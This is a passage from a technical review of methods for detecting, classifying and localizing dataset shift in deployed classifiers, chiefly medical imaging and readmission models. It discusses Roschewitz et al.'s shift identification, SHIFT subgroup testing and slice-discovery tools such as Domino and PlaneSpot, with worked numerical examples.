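An operator needs to know the new patients' outcomes to divide a loss of accuracy among its causes, and in cancer screening a biopsy result can take weeks. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) try to identify the type of shift from the new images alone. Their program labels a detected shift as a prevalence shift, a covariate shift (which for them covers both new scanners and a different mix of patients), or both.

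More disease and a new scanner can be hard to tell apart because both can change a classifier's outputs in the same way. Suppose 4% of a hospital's X-ray patients have pneumonia, and a classifier flags 80% of those patients and 10% of the rest. One month, the share of patients it flags nearly doubles. Pneumonia may have become five times as common, or a new scanner may be making healthy lungs look cloudier, so that the classifier flags about 22% of patients without pneumonia instead of 10%.

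| | Patients with pneumonia | Patients flagged | Flagged patients who have pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4% | 12.8% | 25% |
| More pneumonia | 20% | 24% | 67% |
| New scanner | 4% | 24% | 13% |

Calling a new scanner a covariate shift is slightly imprecise, because covariate shift strictly means that P(Y|X) stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) puts new imaging equipment in a separate category, where P(X|Y) changes but P(Y) doesn't.

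### Testing the outputs and the images

The program uses two tests that react to different things. The first, which Rabanser and colleagues had proposed, runs a KS test on the classifier's predicted probabilities for each class. The second compares the images themselves. A neural network called an encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, which the program condenses to 32. It then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

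MMD² = average similarity within the source + average similarity within the target − 2 × average similarity between them

Similarity is close to 1 for two images with nearly the same numbers and close to 0 for two with very different numbers. If it averages 0.6 within each dataset and 0.5 between them, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. The p-value is the share of random shuffles of the "source" and "target" labels that give an MMD² at least this large.

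The choice of encoder matters a great deal. A pneumonia classifier's internal features mostly represent signs of pneumonia, so a change that has little to do with the disease can fail to show up in them. Roschewitz and colleagues got better results from self-supervised encoders, which learn from images without labels. An encoder trained only on everyday photographs sometimes did better than one trained on the relevant type of medical image.

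In their reply to the reviewers of a 2025 conference version, Roschewitz and colleagues give detection rates for 1,000 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish dataset:

| Change in the new images | Output test | Image test |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia rises from 4% to 20% | 100% | 65% |
| Share of women falls from 51% to 25% | 5% | 100% |
| Share from one of two scanners falls from 42% to 25% | 75% | 100% |

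The 5% is no better than the false-alarm rate, so a monitor that checks only the outputs would miss the change in patients. The two tests together detected nearly all of these shifts.

### From an alarm to a label

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Run both tests. With two classes there are three p-values, so raise an alarm if any of them is below 0.05/3.
2. After an alarm, estimate the prevalence among the new patients from the classifier's outputs.
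3. Resample the reference images, whose labels are known, to match that prevalence.
4. Repeat the image test with the resampled reference. If the difference is no longer significant, label the shift "prevalence".
5. If the images still differ, repeat the output test. If the outputs differed before the resampling but no longer do, label the shift "mixed". Otherwise, label it "covariate".

For the second step, the program uses a method by Wen, Betken and Hang (2024), in *Class Probability Matching with Calibrated Networks for Label Shift Adaptation*. Let w be the new frequency of each class divided by its old frequency. The method looks for the values of w that satisfy, for every class y,

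p(y) = average over new images of [p(y|x) / Σₖ wₖ p(k|x)]

Here p(y) is the old frequency of class y, and p(y|x) is the classifier's probability of class y for image x. The division reweights the new patients to resemble the old ones, so their average probability of pneumonia should return to the old prevalence. In the example, the solution is w = 5 for pneumonia and 0.83 for no pneumonia. The term in brackets is 0.133 for flagged patients and 0.0105 for the rest. The average is 0.24 × 0.133 + 0.76 × 0.0105 = 0.04, which matches the old prevalence, so the estimated new prevalence is 5 × 4% = 20%.

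But the new scanner produces the same outputs, so the estimate is again 20%. After the resampling, the image test should still find a difference because the new scans look different, but the outputs match those of the resampled reference. The program would therefore label the shift "mixed", although pneumonia is no more common than before.

Real classifiers return a range of probabilities, and a scanner will rarely change them exactly as extra disease would. With enough images, the KS test can detect the remaining mismatch. The opposite mistake can happen when disease becomes more common and a new scanner also distorts the outputs. The outputs may then still differ after the resampling, and the shift will be labeled "covariate".

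One reviewer objected that, without labels, a change in prevalence is hard to distinguish from a model's poor generalization to new data. Roschewitz and colleagues replied that they use image features as well as model outputs. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the features can show that the images changed, but not whether prevalence changed too.

Wen and colleagues also assume that P(X|Y) is unchanged and that the classifier's probabilities are accurate. A new scanner can violate both assumptions. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* found that many prevalence estimation methods work well under prevalence shift but not under other shifts, so the estimate is least trustworthy when the shift is mixed.

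*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) takes the stricter view that detecting a prevalence shift requires true labels. A few labels may be enough to detect a large shift. In the example, a radiologist checking 100 randomly chosen patients would expect to find about 20 with pneumonia if the disease had spread, and about four if only the scanner had changed.

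### How often the label is right

Roschewitz and colleagues tested the program on two collections of chest X-rays (PadChest and RSNA Pneumonia), on mammograms from six scanners in the United States (EMBED), and on photographs of the retina from three sources. They used 1,000 to 2,000 reference images, except for the mammograms, where they used 1,000 exams of four images each. They created each shift by changing which images they drew, for example by raising the share of pneumonia cases. They repeated each test 200 times.

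| Simulated change | New images | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, all datasets | 500 | 85% |
| Prevalence, all datasets | 1,000 | 95% |
| Scanner or image source, all datasets | 500 (mammograms: 1,000) | 89% |
| Share of women and prevalence, RSNA | 1,000 | 97% |
| Share of women and prevalence, PadChest | 1,000 | 75% |
| Scanner and prevalence, PadChest | 1,000 | 77% |
| Scanner and prevalence, mammograms | 1,000 | 79% |
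| Image source and prevalence, retina | 1,000 | 100% |

The program is least accurate on mixed shifts. Roschewitz and colleagues conclude that 500 new images are enough for an accuracy above 80% across all shifts and datasets, but their conference version reports an average of 75% for mixed shifts with about that many images. When there was no shift, the program falsely detected one about 5% of the time, and slightly more often on mammograms.

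The scanner tests are also easier than many real cases, because they mostly changed the proportions of scanners already in the reference data. When a hospital installs a scanner model whose images its classifier has never processed, the outputs could change much more. Still, the PadChest scanner shift often changed the outputs too, and the program usually labelled such shifts correctly.

An operator can't tell from a "covariate" label whether the scanner or the patients changed. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest checking recorded details such as scanner model, age and sex. These records can't replace the image test, because the cause may be something nobody recorded.

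### Matching the correction to the shift

An operator who knows the type of shift can choose a suitable correction. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) proposes a label-free method for scanner changes. It replaces each new output with the reference output at the same percentile. If 90% of new patients score below 0.6 and 90% of reference patients scored below 0.4, an output of 0.6 becomes 0.4.

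The correction was tested on a breast cancer classifier whose threshold had been set using one manufacturer's scanner. On another manufacturer's scanner, it raised sensitivity plus specificity minus one (0 for guessing, 1 for a perfect classifier) from 0.30 to 0.65. On two further scanners, it hardly changed this figure but largely restored the intended balance between missed cancers and false alarms. Scans from about 250 women on a new scanner were enough to make the correction.

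The method assumes that prevalence is roughly the same as before. In the pneumonia example, it would bring the share of flagged patients back down to 12.8%. If 20% of patients really had pneumonia, the classifier would miss 36% of those cases even if every flag were correct. Before the correction, it missed 20% of them. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues warn against using their method automatically when the cause of a shift is unknown.

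A prevalence shift instead calls for recalibration, which adjusts the predicted probabilities to the new frequency of disease. Wen and colleagues give the formula:

q(y|x) = w_y p(y|x) / Σₖ wₖ p(k|x)

With the weights from the example, this multiplies every patient's odds of pneumonia by six. A flagged patient's probability rises from 25% to 67%, which is correct if pneumonia has spread. If the new scanner caused the extra flags, the true probability is 13%, so recalibrating would make the prediction much worse.

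The best evidence for recalibration comes from Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*. They trained classifiers for 30 medical imaging tasks and tested them on data in which one class was up to ten times as common as another. The predicted probabilities became less accurate as the class frequencies moved away from those in the development data. Temperature scaling, a popular remedy that divides all of a model's raw scores by the same number, wasn't enough. It leaves a prediction of 50% at 50%, even when a sixfold increase in the odds of disease should raise it to 86%.

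Godau and colleagues also added a constant to each class's score and weighted the classes by their expected frequency. This kept the predicted probabilities accurate and reduced the penalty for wrong decisions by 25% on average. But they supplied the true prevalence, or a slightly altered version of it, so the results could be worse if the prevalence were estimated from a classifier's outputs.

Recalibration also can't make a classifier better at separating sick patients from healthy ones. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition to detect early cancer in the oesophagus. About one training image in 20 showed a lesion, but the organizers scored the programs on 100 normal images for each one showing a lesion. Several of the 11 teams' programs separated lesions from normal images well, but for most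 of them only a small share of alarms were correct.

When lesions are rarer, a larger share of alarms is almost unavoidably false. If a program finds 90% of lesions and wrongly flags 10% of normal images, about one in three of its alarms is correct at the training ratio, but only one in 12 at the competition's ratio. Recalibration would make the program's probabilities more accurate, but the hospital would need a better program to get fewer false alarms without missing more lesions.

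So there is good evidence that each correction works for the shift it was designed for, but less evidence that labelling shifts automatically leads to better decisions. Another reviewer pointed out that Roschewitz and colleagues never applied a correction after identifying a shift. In reply, they cited earlier work on shift-specific corrections but did not test identification and correction together.

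### When a large shift does no harm

Identifying the type of shift correctly still doesn't show whether the model got worse. In Guan and Zhou's pathology study, images from both new hospitals had shifted greatly, but AUC fell at only one. Prevalence can't explain the difference, because they made every batch half tumour and half normal. Both hospitals had the same type of shift, a change in the images alone, but only one needed a remedy.

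The comparison used 20 batches of 5,000 images from each hospital, and batches from the same hospital gave nearly the same result. The 40 batches therefore amount to little more than two observations, one per hospital. That is too few to establish how closely loss of performance follows the size of a shift in general, but enough to refute the rule that a large shift means a worse model.

Guan and Zhou propose monitoring the model's confidence as well. If p is the predicted probability of a tumour, their index is

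confidence = 2 × average of |p − 0.5|

This measure is 0 if every prediction is 50% and 1 if every prediction is 0% or 100%. It fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the hospital where AUC dropped and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the other. An operator can calculate it without labels, but results from two hospitals are weak evidence that it works elsewhere. It could also rise while accuracy fell, for example if a scanner made normal tissue look clearly like a tumour.

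The harm also depends on the model. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues had tested a different classifier on images from the same two hospitals, and its AUC remained stable at both. They had trained it on over 300,000 images from the three reference hospitals, whereas Guan and Zhou's model had never trained on this collection. A distance computed only from the images would be the same for both models, so any alert it triggered for Guan and Zhou's model would also have been triggered for the other classifier. The scanner correction wouldn't have improved the AUC of Guan and Zhou's model either, because it keeps the scores in the same order and AUC depends only on that order.

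## Finding the patients for whom a readmission model got worse

A model's average accuracy at a new hospital can hide the patients for whom it fails. Singh and colleagues studied a model that predicts which heart failure patients will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. The model was trained on records from an academic hospital, and its accuracy was 6.1 percentage points lower at a safety-net hospital, which treats people whether or not they can pay.

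That figure alone doesn't show that the model has a fault. At the academic hospital, 12.4% of patients returned within 30 days, compared with 18.5% at the safety-net hospital. A rule that predicts "no return" for everyone would also have lost 6.1 points, with its accuracy falling from 87.6% to 81.5%. To choose a response, an operator needs to know whether accuracy fell for all patients or mainly for some, and what those patients have in common.

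### Regions where the data changed

One can start by looking for the kinds of patients who became more or less common, without asking about accuracy yet. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*, call the region where the data changed the drift locus. It is the smallest region L such that the source distribution p and the target distribution q agree on everything outside it:

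p(A \ L) = q(A \ L) for every set A

Here A \ L means the part of A that lies outside L. Hinder and colleagues add in their survey that there is only one such region in all practically relevant cases, and that it is empty only if nothing changed. So there is a single right answer to where the data changed, whereas infinitely many transport maps can describe how they changed.

A domain classifier can estimate the locus. With equal amounts of source and target data, the ideal classifier returns 0.5 for every point outside the locus and some other value inside it. Suppose two age groups each make up 10% of the source patients, but 5% and 15% of the target patients, while the other 80% stay the same. The classifier returns 0.33 for the first group, 0.6 for the second and 0.5 for everyone else, so the locus consists of the two age groups.

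Shares have to add up to 100%, so if dialysis patients go from 2% to 4% of the total, everyone else goes from 98% to 96%. By this definition, the locus is then strictly the whole population. But the classifier returns 0.67 for dialysis patients and 0.495 for the rest, and Hinder and colleagues mark a point as shifted only if the classifier's output is far enough from the overall share of target data. They measure that distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is about a thousand times larger for dialysis patients than for the others, so almost any threshold would separate the two groups.

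Sometimes a shift affects every part of the data. Hinder and colleagues give the example of a worn sensor that alters every reading after a certain date. An operator then needs a description of how the readings changed, because knowing where in the data the change occurred helps very little.

Finding the right region also takes more data than detecting a shift. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) simulates a variable with five categories and a shift concentrated on two of them. With 500 observations in each sample, the test decisively rejected the hypothesis of no shift, but the method identified exactly the right categories only 61% of the time. That rose to 83% with 1,000 observations and 98% with 5,000.

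Finding a shift across many features also requires a way to group the points. One old method cuts the data space in half along each feature in turn and compares the source and target counts in each cell. Because the cuts don't depend on where the shift is, the cells often match it poorly. A decision tree trained to separate source from target finds better groups, but testing them requires points that weren't used to train the tree, which leaves few points per group.

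In *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2026) test individual points instead of testing each group separately. They train a classifier on a random resample of the data, then use the points left out to learn which outputs are unusual for source points and which are unusual for target points. They count a point as shifted if its output would be very unusual for a source point or a target point. They repeat this with many resamples and take each point's median p-value.

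They tested it on photographs in which the only change was that a fish faced left before the shift and right after it. With decision trees and several hundred resamples, the method had about a 90% chance of ranking a shifted image above an unshifted one. This took 250 images from each period, and 98 of the 500 showed fish. With less data, no method did better than chance. A person would spot this difference in a few pairs of photographs, so localizing a subtle shift among a few hundred patients may well be infeasible.

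### From changed regions to harmed patients

Patients unlike those in the development data are a reasonable place to look for worse performance, although a model doesn't necessarily get worse wherever the data changed. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) splits the patients at several new hospitals into those who resemble the development data and those who don't. The model did markedly worse for the unfamiliar patients at every hospital. At three hospitals, these patients were a substantial share of the total, and the paper recommends adapting the model to them. At two others they were few, so it recommends using the model unchanged with a filter that flags them.

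Monitoring the overall error rate can miss a harmed group. Suppose the error rate rises from 10% to 30% for one patient in twenty and stays at 10% for the rest. The overall rate rises only to 11%, and with 1,000 patients in each dataset, chance often produces a gap that large. Among the 50 affected patients in each dataset, the rise of 20 points is about 2.6 standard errors, but the operator could detect this only by knowing which patients to check.

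*A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2024) confirmed that common detectors may miss a shift confined to a small subgroup. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) runs a separate monitor for each region of the data, which caught regional changes that were diluted in the overall error rate. Its comparisons suggest that running more monitors isn't enough unless the regions are meaningful. The method works only if someone has chosen suitable regions beforehand.

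### Testing for a harmed subgroup

SHIFT, Singh and colleagues' method, searches for a subgroup for which the model got worse and then tests it. An expert first chooses ε, the smallest subgroup size worth an alarm, and τ, the largest tolerable rise in the subgroup's error rate. For the readmission model, ε was 5% of patients and τ was 2 percentage points.

Let Z₀(x) be the model's error rate for patients with features x if outcomes depend on features as in the source, and Z₁(x) the same if they do so as in the target. The performance decay in a subgroup A is then

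E_target[Z₁ − Z₀ | A] + (E_target[Z₀ | A] − E_source[Z₀ | A])

The first term is the harm from outcome shift and the second is the harm from covariate shift. This is the usual split of an average performance drop, applied within a subgroup. SHIFT tests two null hypotheses:

- In every subgroup of at least size ε, the harm from outcome shift is at most τ.
- In every subgroup of at least size ε, the harm from covariate shift is at most τ.

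In the earlier example, older patients become more common and the error rate among them rises from 28% to 57%. When the inputs are changed first, outcome shift adds 8 points to the error rate across all patients, but 29 points among older patients. Covariate shift can harm a subgroup only by changing the mix of patients within it, so it adds nothing among older patients if age is the only feature.

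There are infinitely many possible subgroups, and some will look harmed by chance. SHIFT therefore splits the data in two. It uses the first part to fit models of Z₀ and Z₁ and select every patient for whom the estimated difference exceeds τ, then tests that one group on the second part. Because the second part wasn't used to choose the group, the p-value needs no correction for the search. For covariate shift, SHIFT tries a range of rules for forming a group, because the harm depends on the whole mix of patients in the group.

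Errors in the fitted models could still produce a false alarm. If the model of Z₀ predicts an error rate of 10% for patients whose true rate is 14%, the 4-point difference looks like outcome shift. The "debiased" part of the test corrects for this by combining the fitted models with reweighting, much as Quintas-Martinez and colleagues do. In a simulation with no outcome shift, the uncorrected test falsely detected a shift, while the debiased test kept false alarms at the intended rate.

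In another simulation, the outcome shift affected 7.8% of the data and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.5 points. SHIFT detected it in 56% of trials, compared with 26% and 6% for two kernel tests, and recovered the true subgroup with 74% accuracy. It detected a covariate shift in 94% of trials but recovered the subgroup with only 42% accuracy. A rejection is therefore good evidence that the group SHIFT tested got worse on average, but much weaker evidence about the group's exact boundaries. The operator also sees only an approximation of the group, because a separate program summarizes it in short rules.

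The covariate test can also find groups that make no practical sense. Suppose half of the patients at both hospitals are older, and the model makes more mistakes for them. Suppose also that 20% of patients at the first hospital and 60% at the second have digital admission forms, regardless of age. A group made up of older patients with digital forms and younger patients with paper ones would then be 20% older patients at the first hospital and 60% at the second. Its error rate would rise, although the form has nothing to do with anyone's health. To avoid this, Singh and colleagues drop features that are uncorrelated with the model's errors before they run the covariate test. This left 20 of the 27 readmission features. A feature with a weak correlation could still cause the problem, so someone should check that a reported subgroup is plausible.

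### Variables that could account for the harm

If SHIFT finds a harmed subgroup, it checks whether a shift in a few variables could account for the harm. For covariate shift, it supposes that only the chosen variables x_s changed their distribution, and that the other features depend on them as before:

q(x_s) p(other features | x_s)

For outcome shift, it assumes that a patient's new risk depends only on the old risk and the chosen variables. For example, patients with an old risk of 20% might now have a risk of 35% if they often visit the emergency department, and still 20% otherwise.

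The null hypothesis for each candidate is that it leaves at most τ of the harm unexplained in every subgroup of at least size ε. SHIFT flags the candidate if the test does not reject this hypothesis (p > 0.05). A flagged variable is therefore only one that the test did not rule out as an explanation, whereas a flagged subgroup is evidence of harm. SHIFT's diagram colours both red and uses a variable's p-value as its "flag strength", although a high p-value can come from having too few patients.

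The table shows how much this matters when the error rate in a subgroup rises from 20% to 30%, the tolerance is 2 points, and a candidate variable explains none of the rise. It uses a plain comparison of error rates, which is simpler than SHIFT's test.

| Patients in the subgroup at each hospital | Chance of flagging the irrelevant variable |
|---|---|
| 25 | 84% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 400 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1% |

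Singh and colleagues detected shifts with as few as 500 data points, where a 5% subgroup has 25 members, but they recommend subgroups of at least 100. In this example, most irrelevant variables would still be flagged even with 100 patients. They acknowledge that the debiased test tends to flag more variables than necessary, but argue that this is desirable for anyone who doesn't want to miss a possible remedy. That seems right if each flag takes an afternoon to check, but not if it leads directly to a new model.

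An expert who raises the tolerance τ to get fewer alarms also makes SHIFT accept variables that explain less of the harm. Suppose a subgroup's error rate rises by 10 points and a variable explains 4 of them. With τ at 5 points and plenty of data, SHIFT reports the subgroup and rejects the variable, because the 6 unexplained points exceed τ. With τ at 7, it still reports the subgroup but flags the variable as an explanation, even though the variable explains less than half of the increase.

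### Emergency visits extracted in two ways

For the readmission model, Singh and colleagues compared 7,468 patients from the academic hospital with 6,515 from the safety-net hospital. SHIFT detected significant harm from both covariate and outcome shift. The covariate test identified a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the safety-net patients and for which accuracy fell by 15.4 points. If this subgroup was equally common at both hospitals, it would account for a loss of 0.418 × 15.4 = 6.4 points, slightly more than the overall loss. The model would then have done about as well as before for everyone else.

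SHIFT tested four candidate explanations: the number of emergency department visits, demographics, vital signs and laboratory values. The number of visits, which was also the model's most important input, ranked first for both kinds of shift. Singh and colleagues took this as a hint that the variable's definition had changed. A changed definition, like the new LDH kit at Clalit, can cause both kinds of shift at once.

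They found that the hospitals had used different methods to extract the visits from their records. After they corrected the extraction, the covariate test was no longer significant.

This is strong evidence that the flag pointed to a real fault, because people confirmed the fault in the records. The subgroup contained about 2,700 safety-net patients, so a shortage of data probably didn't cause the flag. The evidence that the repair restored accuracy is weaker, because Singh and colleagues give no accuracy for the corrected data, and a non-significant test doesn't prove that the harm is gone. They also don't say whether the harm from outcome shift persisted.

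In their appendix, they explain the same finding differently. They expect a large loss among patients with many emergency visits because safety-net patients go to emergency departments for very different reasons. This is plausible, at least in part, but an operator who had accepted it might never have checked the extraction.

### Updating an insurance model for Louisiana

Singh and colleagues also tested whether SHIFT's output leads to a better model update. They trained a neural network on census data from Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance, then applied it in Louisiana, where coverage was 40.4%, compared with 19.9% in Nebraska. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points. The outcome test found a subgroup, making up 50.6% of the Louisiana data, for which accuracy fell by 19.4 points. The subgroup included people who were unemployed or whose parents were not in the labour force.

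They sorted the 34 features into five categories, and SHIFT flagged demographics as a possible explanation for both kinds of shift. The choice of categories influences this result, because demographics contained 15 features and education only four, and a larger set can usually account for more. Parents' employment status, which helped to define the harmed subgroup, was in the health category.

For the targeted update, they trained a new model on the old predictions and the demographic features, and used it only for the harmed subgroup, keeping the old predictions for everyone else. They compared this with retraining on all features for everyone, and with an update for everyone based on the employment features that a competing method had flagged. The table shows AUC with 95% confidence intervals, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

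| Model | Everyone | Subgroup harmed by the move to Louisiana | Subgroup harmed by full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2 (67.0–71.4) | 59.0 (55.3–62.3) | – |
| Full retraining | 73.0 (71.0–75.0) | 67.3 (64.0–70.4) | 41.8 (24.6–59.2) |
| Employment features only | 73.0 (71.0–75.1) | 64.9 (61.6–67.9) | – |
| Targeted update | 74.8 (72.8–76.8) | 67.7 (64.4–70.4) | 66.4 (46.8–83.6) |

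Any update was clearly better than none. It is much less certain that the targeted update was better than full retraining, because its advantage was only 1.8 points overall and the intervals overlap. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, especially since every model was tested on the same 2,440 people, but Singh and colleagues don't report a direct test of it. The two updates did almost equally well in the subgroup for which the model had got worse after the move to Louisiana.

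The largest difference is in the last column, where full retraining did worse than guessing. But Singh and colleagues found that subgroup by running SHIFT again to look for people whom the retraining had harmed, so the comparison favours the targeted update. The intervals are also very wide. The targeted update differed from full retraining in both the people it covered and the features it used, so we can't tell from this experiment whether finding the subgroup or the variables helped more. The safest argument for the targeted update is that it doesn't change predictions for people outside the harmed subgroup.

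### Subgroups behind a change in predictions

SHIFT needs outcomes, which take a month to arrive for readmissions. ShapShift, by Bewley and colleagues, can run immediately because it explains a change in the model's average prediction rather than in its accuracy. It divides that change among the subgroups that grew or shrank.

The subgroups come from the branches of a decision tree. If the model is a forest of trees, ShapShift analyses each tree separately and keeps the one that leaves the least of the change unexplained. Bewley and colleagues applied it to a forest of 100 trees that predicts whether breast tumours are malignant. The predicted malignancy rate was 25.3 points lower for cases reported after January 1989 than for cases reported in that month. One tree left 31.2% of this change unexplained and another only 0.4%. Using the second tree, ShapShift attributed most of the fall to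 a larger share of samples with a low score for "normal nucleoli", a feature of the cell nucleus.

A small unexplained part can be misleading, though, because changes in different subgroups can cancel out. Suppose a tree divides patients into two equal subgroups whose sizes don't change, and the average prediction rises by 10 points in one and falls by 10 in the other. The unexplained part is then zero, although the tree explains neither change. Choosing the best of 100 trees makes such cancellation more likely. Several trees may also explain nearly all of a change through different subgroups, but ShapShift shows only one of them.

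For other kinds of model, ShapShift grows a tree to keep the average prediction within each subgroup stable between source and target. On diabetes data, this tree left 8.1% of the change in a neural network's predictions unexplained, compared with 73% for one grown in the ordinary way.

Bewley and colleagues acknowledge that ShapShift can't explain why a subgroup grew or shrank. The tumour samples might reflect a biological difference or a change in who got tested. At the safety-net hospital, ShapShift might well have drawn attention to emergency visits before any outcomes were known, but it couldn't have shown whether the new predictions were wrong. For instance, a rise in average predicted risk from 12.4% to 18.5% would have matched the rise in actual readmissions.

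## Searching for groups of inputs on which a model fails

As in the flu example, covariate shift can lower a model's accuracy even if the model does no worse on any particular kind of input. Suppose a model is right on 50% of the inputs in one group and 90% of all others. If the group makes up 5% of the source data, overall accuracy is 0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 90% = 88%. If it makes up 25% of the target data, overall accuracy falls to 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 90% = 80%. The 8-point loss equals the increase in the group's share (0.20) times the accuracy gap between the group and the other inputs (40 points).

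A test for performance decay would not flag this group, because its accuracy is 50% in both datasets. But an operator who had found the group in the source data could predict the loss from the group's new share, without waiting for outcomes. Slice discovery is the search for such groups. Some methods combine recorded attributes, while others group examples by their content.

### Combining recorded attributes

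The number of possible slices grows very quickly with the number of attributes. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 3.5 billion, because a slice can require, rule out or ignore each one. *SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) still finds the worst slices exactly without checking every slice, because adding a condition can never make a slice larger or increase its total error. If only 40 patients are over 80 and on dialysis, and the smallest slice of interest has 50 patients, the program can skip every slice that adds a third condition to those two. The slices can overlap, unlike the branches of a decision tree.

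*Nazar* (Hao, Karayanni and colleagues, 2023) runs a similar search without outcomes, for image classifiers on mobile phones. Each phone flags an image as drifted if the model's highest class probability is below a threshold, by default 0.9. The phone sends the flag, time, place and device to a central log, and the system looks up the weather. In the paper's five-image example, both images taken in snow are flagged, and so is one of the three taken on clear days, which is a false alarm. The risk ratio for an attribute is the share of images flagged among those with the attribute, divided by the share flagged among those without it.

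| Attributes | Images | Flagged | Flagged among other images | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 2 | 100% | 33% | 3 |
| Snow and New York | 1 | 100% | 50% | 2 |
| New York | 3 | 67% | 50% | 1.3 |

All three rows pass Nazar's thresholds, although snow is the only real cause. The program first merges "snow and New York" into "snow", which covers more images and ranks higher. It then removes the flags from all snowy images and checks New York again. One in three New York images still has a flag, which is below the required 51%, so the program keeps only snow.

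Hao and colleagues tested the search on animal photographs with artificial rain, snow and fog. They scored how well the groups of images matched the true causes, with 1 as a perfect match. The full procedure scored 1 in seven of eight scenarios and 0.87 in the other. Without the two clean-up steps, the lowest score was 0.77.

Identifying the right cause matters because Nazar adapts a separate model to each cause. A model adapted to fog was right on 67% of foggy images, but on only 27% of clean images and 16% of images with other disturbances.

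The flags record low confidence, not errors, so Nazar can miss a group on which the model is wrong with high confidence. Nazar can also identify only those causes that are recorded in the log. Hao and colleagues give the example of a faulty lens from one manufacturer. If the log doesn't list lenses, Nazar may attribute the failures to a phone model or a city.

### Clustering by content and errors

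Embedding methods don't need anyone to have recorded the relevant attribute. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, give the example of models that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays partly by the chest drains used to treat them. Such models often miss collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, and the records may not mention drains at all. Domino looks for such groups in three steps:

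1. Embed: an encoder trained on pairs of images and texts gives each image numbers close to those of texts that describe it.
2. Slice: a clustering program groups images that have similar numbers, the same true label and the same prediction.
3. Describe: the program averages the numbers in a slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and picks the best-matching phrase from a prepared list.

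In the second step, the program scores how well an image fits a slice by

P(slice) × P(numbers | slice) × P(true label | slice)^γ × P(prediction | slice)^γ

The setting γ controls how much the errors count. Suppose an X-ray of a collapsed lung fits two equally large slices of collapsed lungs equally well by its numbers. The model classifies 80% of the first slice as healthy and 10% of the second. If it also classifies this X-ray as healthy, the X-ray is 8 times as likely to belong to the first slice as to the second when γ is 1, and 64 times as likely when γ is 2. When γ is 0, the errors don't matter. A high γ gives slices with consistent errors, but the images in each slice may have little else in common.

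Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 test cases from photographs, X-rays and brain recordings. In each, they made one group rare, tied it to a misleading attribute or gave it some wrong labels. Their method, Domino, identified the right group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, it ranked the group's name first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of failure. But for failures caused by misleading attributes, sorting the photographs by true label and prediction worked better than Domino's clustering. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give people a false sense of security about groups the tools miss.

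d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, use the failing model's own internal features and search for one region where its average loss is high. An example with features x gets the weight

k = max(1 − τ(x − μ)², 0)

The program adjusts the centre μ and the width, set by τ, to maximize the weighted average loss. The weights must add up to at least a set minimum, usually 2% of the dataset for images, because otherwise the region would shrink to the single worst example.

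On Amazon reviews, this search found a group of Spanish reviews that a model trained on English text consistently classified as negative. The individual reviews with the highest loss were almost all mislabelled, such as a complaint with a five-star rating. Someone who looked only at those reviews would have found bad labels instead of a weakness in the model.

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) propose a simpler method, PlaneSpot, in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. They compress the model's features to two dimensions, add the model's confidence as a third, cluster the points, and rank the clusters by error rate times number of errors. To compare methods, they train models to fail on one to three known groups by mislabelling those groups in the training data.

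| Method | Groups found, synthetic images | False slices, synthetic images | Groups found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |

All three did much worse on photographs than on synthetic images, even though the required match between a slice and a group was lower for photographs (50% rather than 80%). They also found a smaller share of the groups when a model failed on several, often because they merged two groups into one slice.

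### Planted groups in four datasets

Domino takes its descriptions from a separate network, so they may refer to something the failing model never used. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by studying concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as "forest" or "medium size", and then predict the label from those concepts alone.

CB-SLICE takes only the images that the model misclassified. For each class, it selects the ten concepts that affect the predictions most, using the score

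T = (1 − c) D(y₀, y) + c D(y₁, y)

Here c is the model's probability that the concept is present, y is its prediction, and y₀ and y₁ are its predictions with the concept set to absent and to present. D measures how much the prediction changes. The program then clusters the images by their scores on these concepts, favouring clusters whose images share the same concept mistakes. It describes each slice by the concepts that most affect which images belong to it.

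The selection may miss confident mistakes. In these models, the label depends only on whether c is above or below one half, so it changes only if the concept is flipped. If the model wrongly assigns a concept a probability of 99%, the flip gets a weight of 0.01, compared with 0.4 for a probability of 60%.

Konforti and colleagues used four datasets with known weak groups. Most of these groups are exceptions to a pattern in the training data, such as 95% of land birds appearing on land.

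| Dataset | Task | Known weak groups (accuracy) | Accuracy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land bird or water bird | Land birds on water (82%), water birds on land (48%) | 92–100% |
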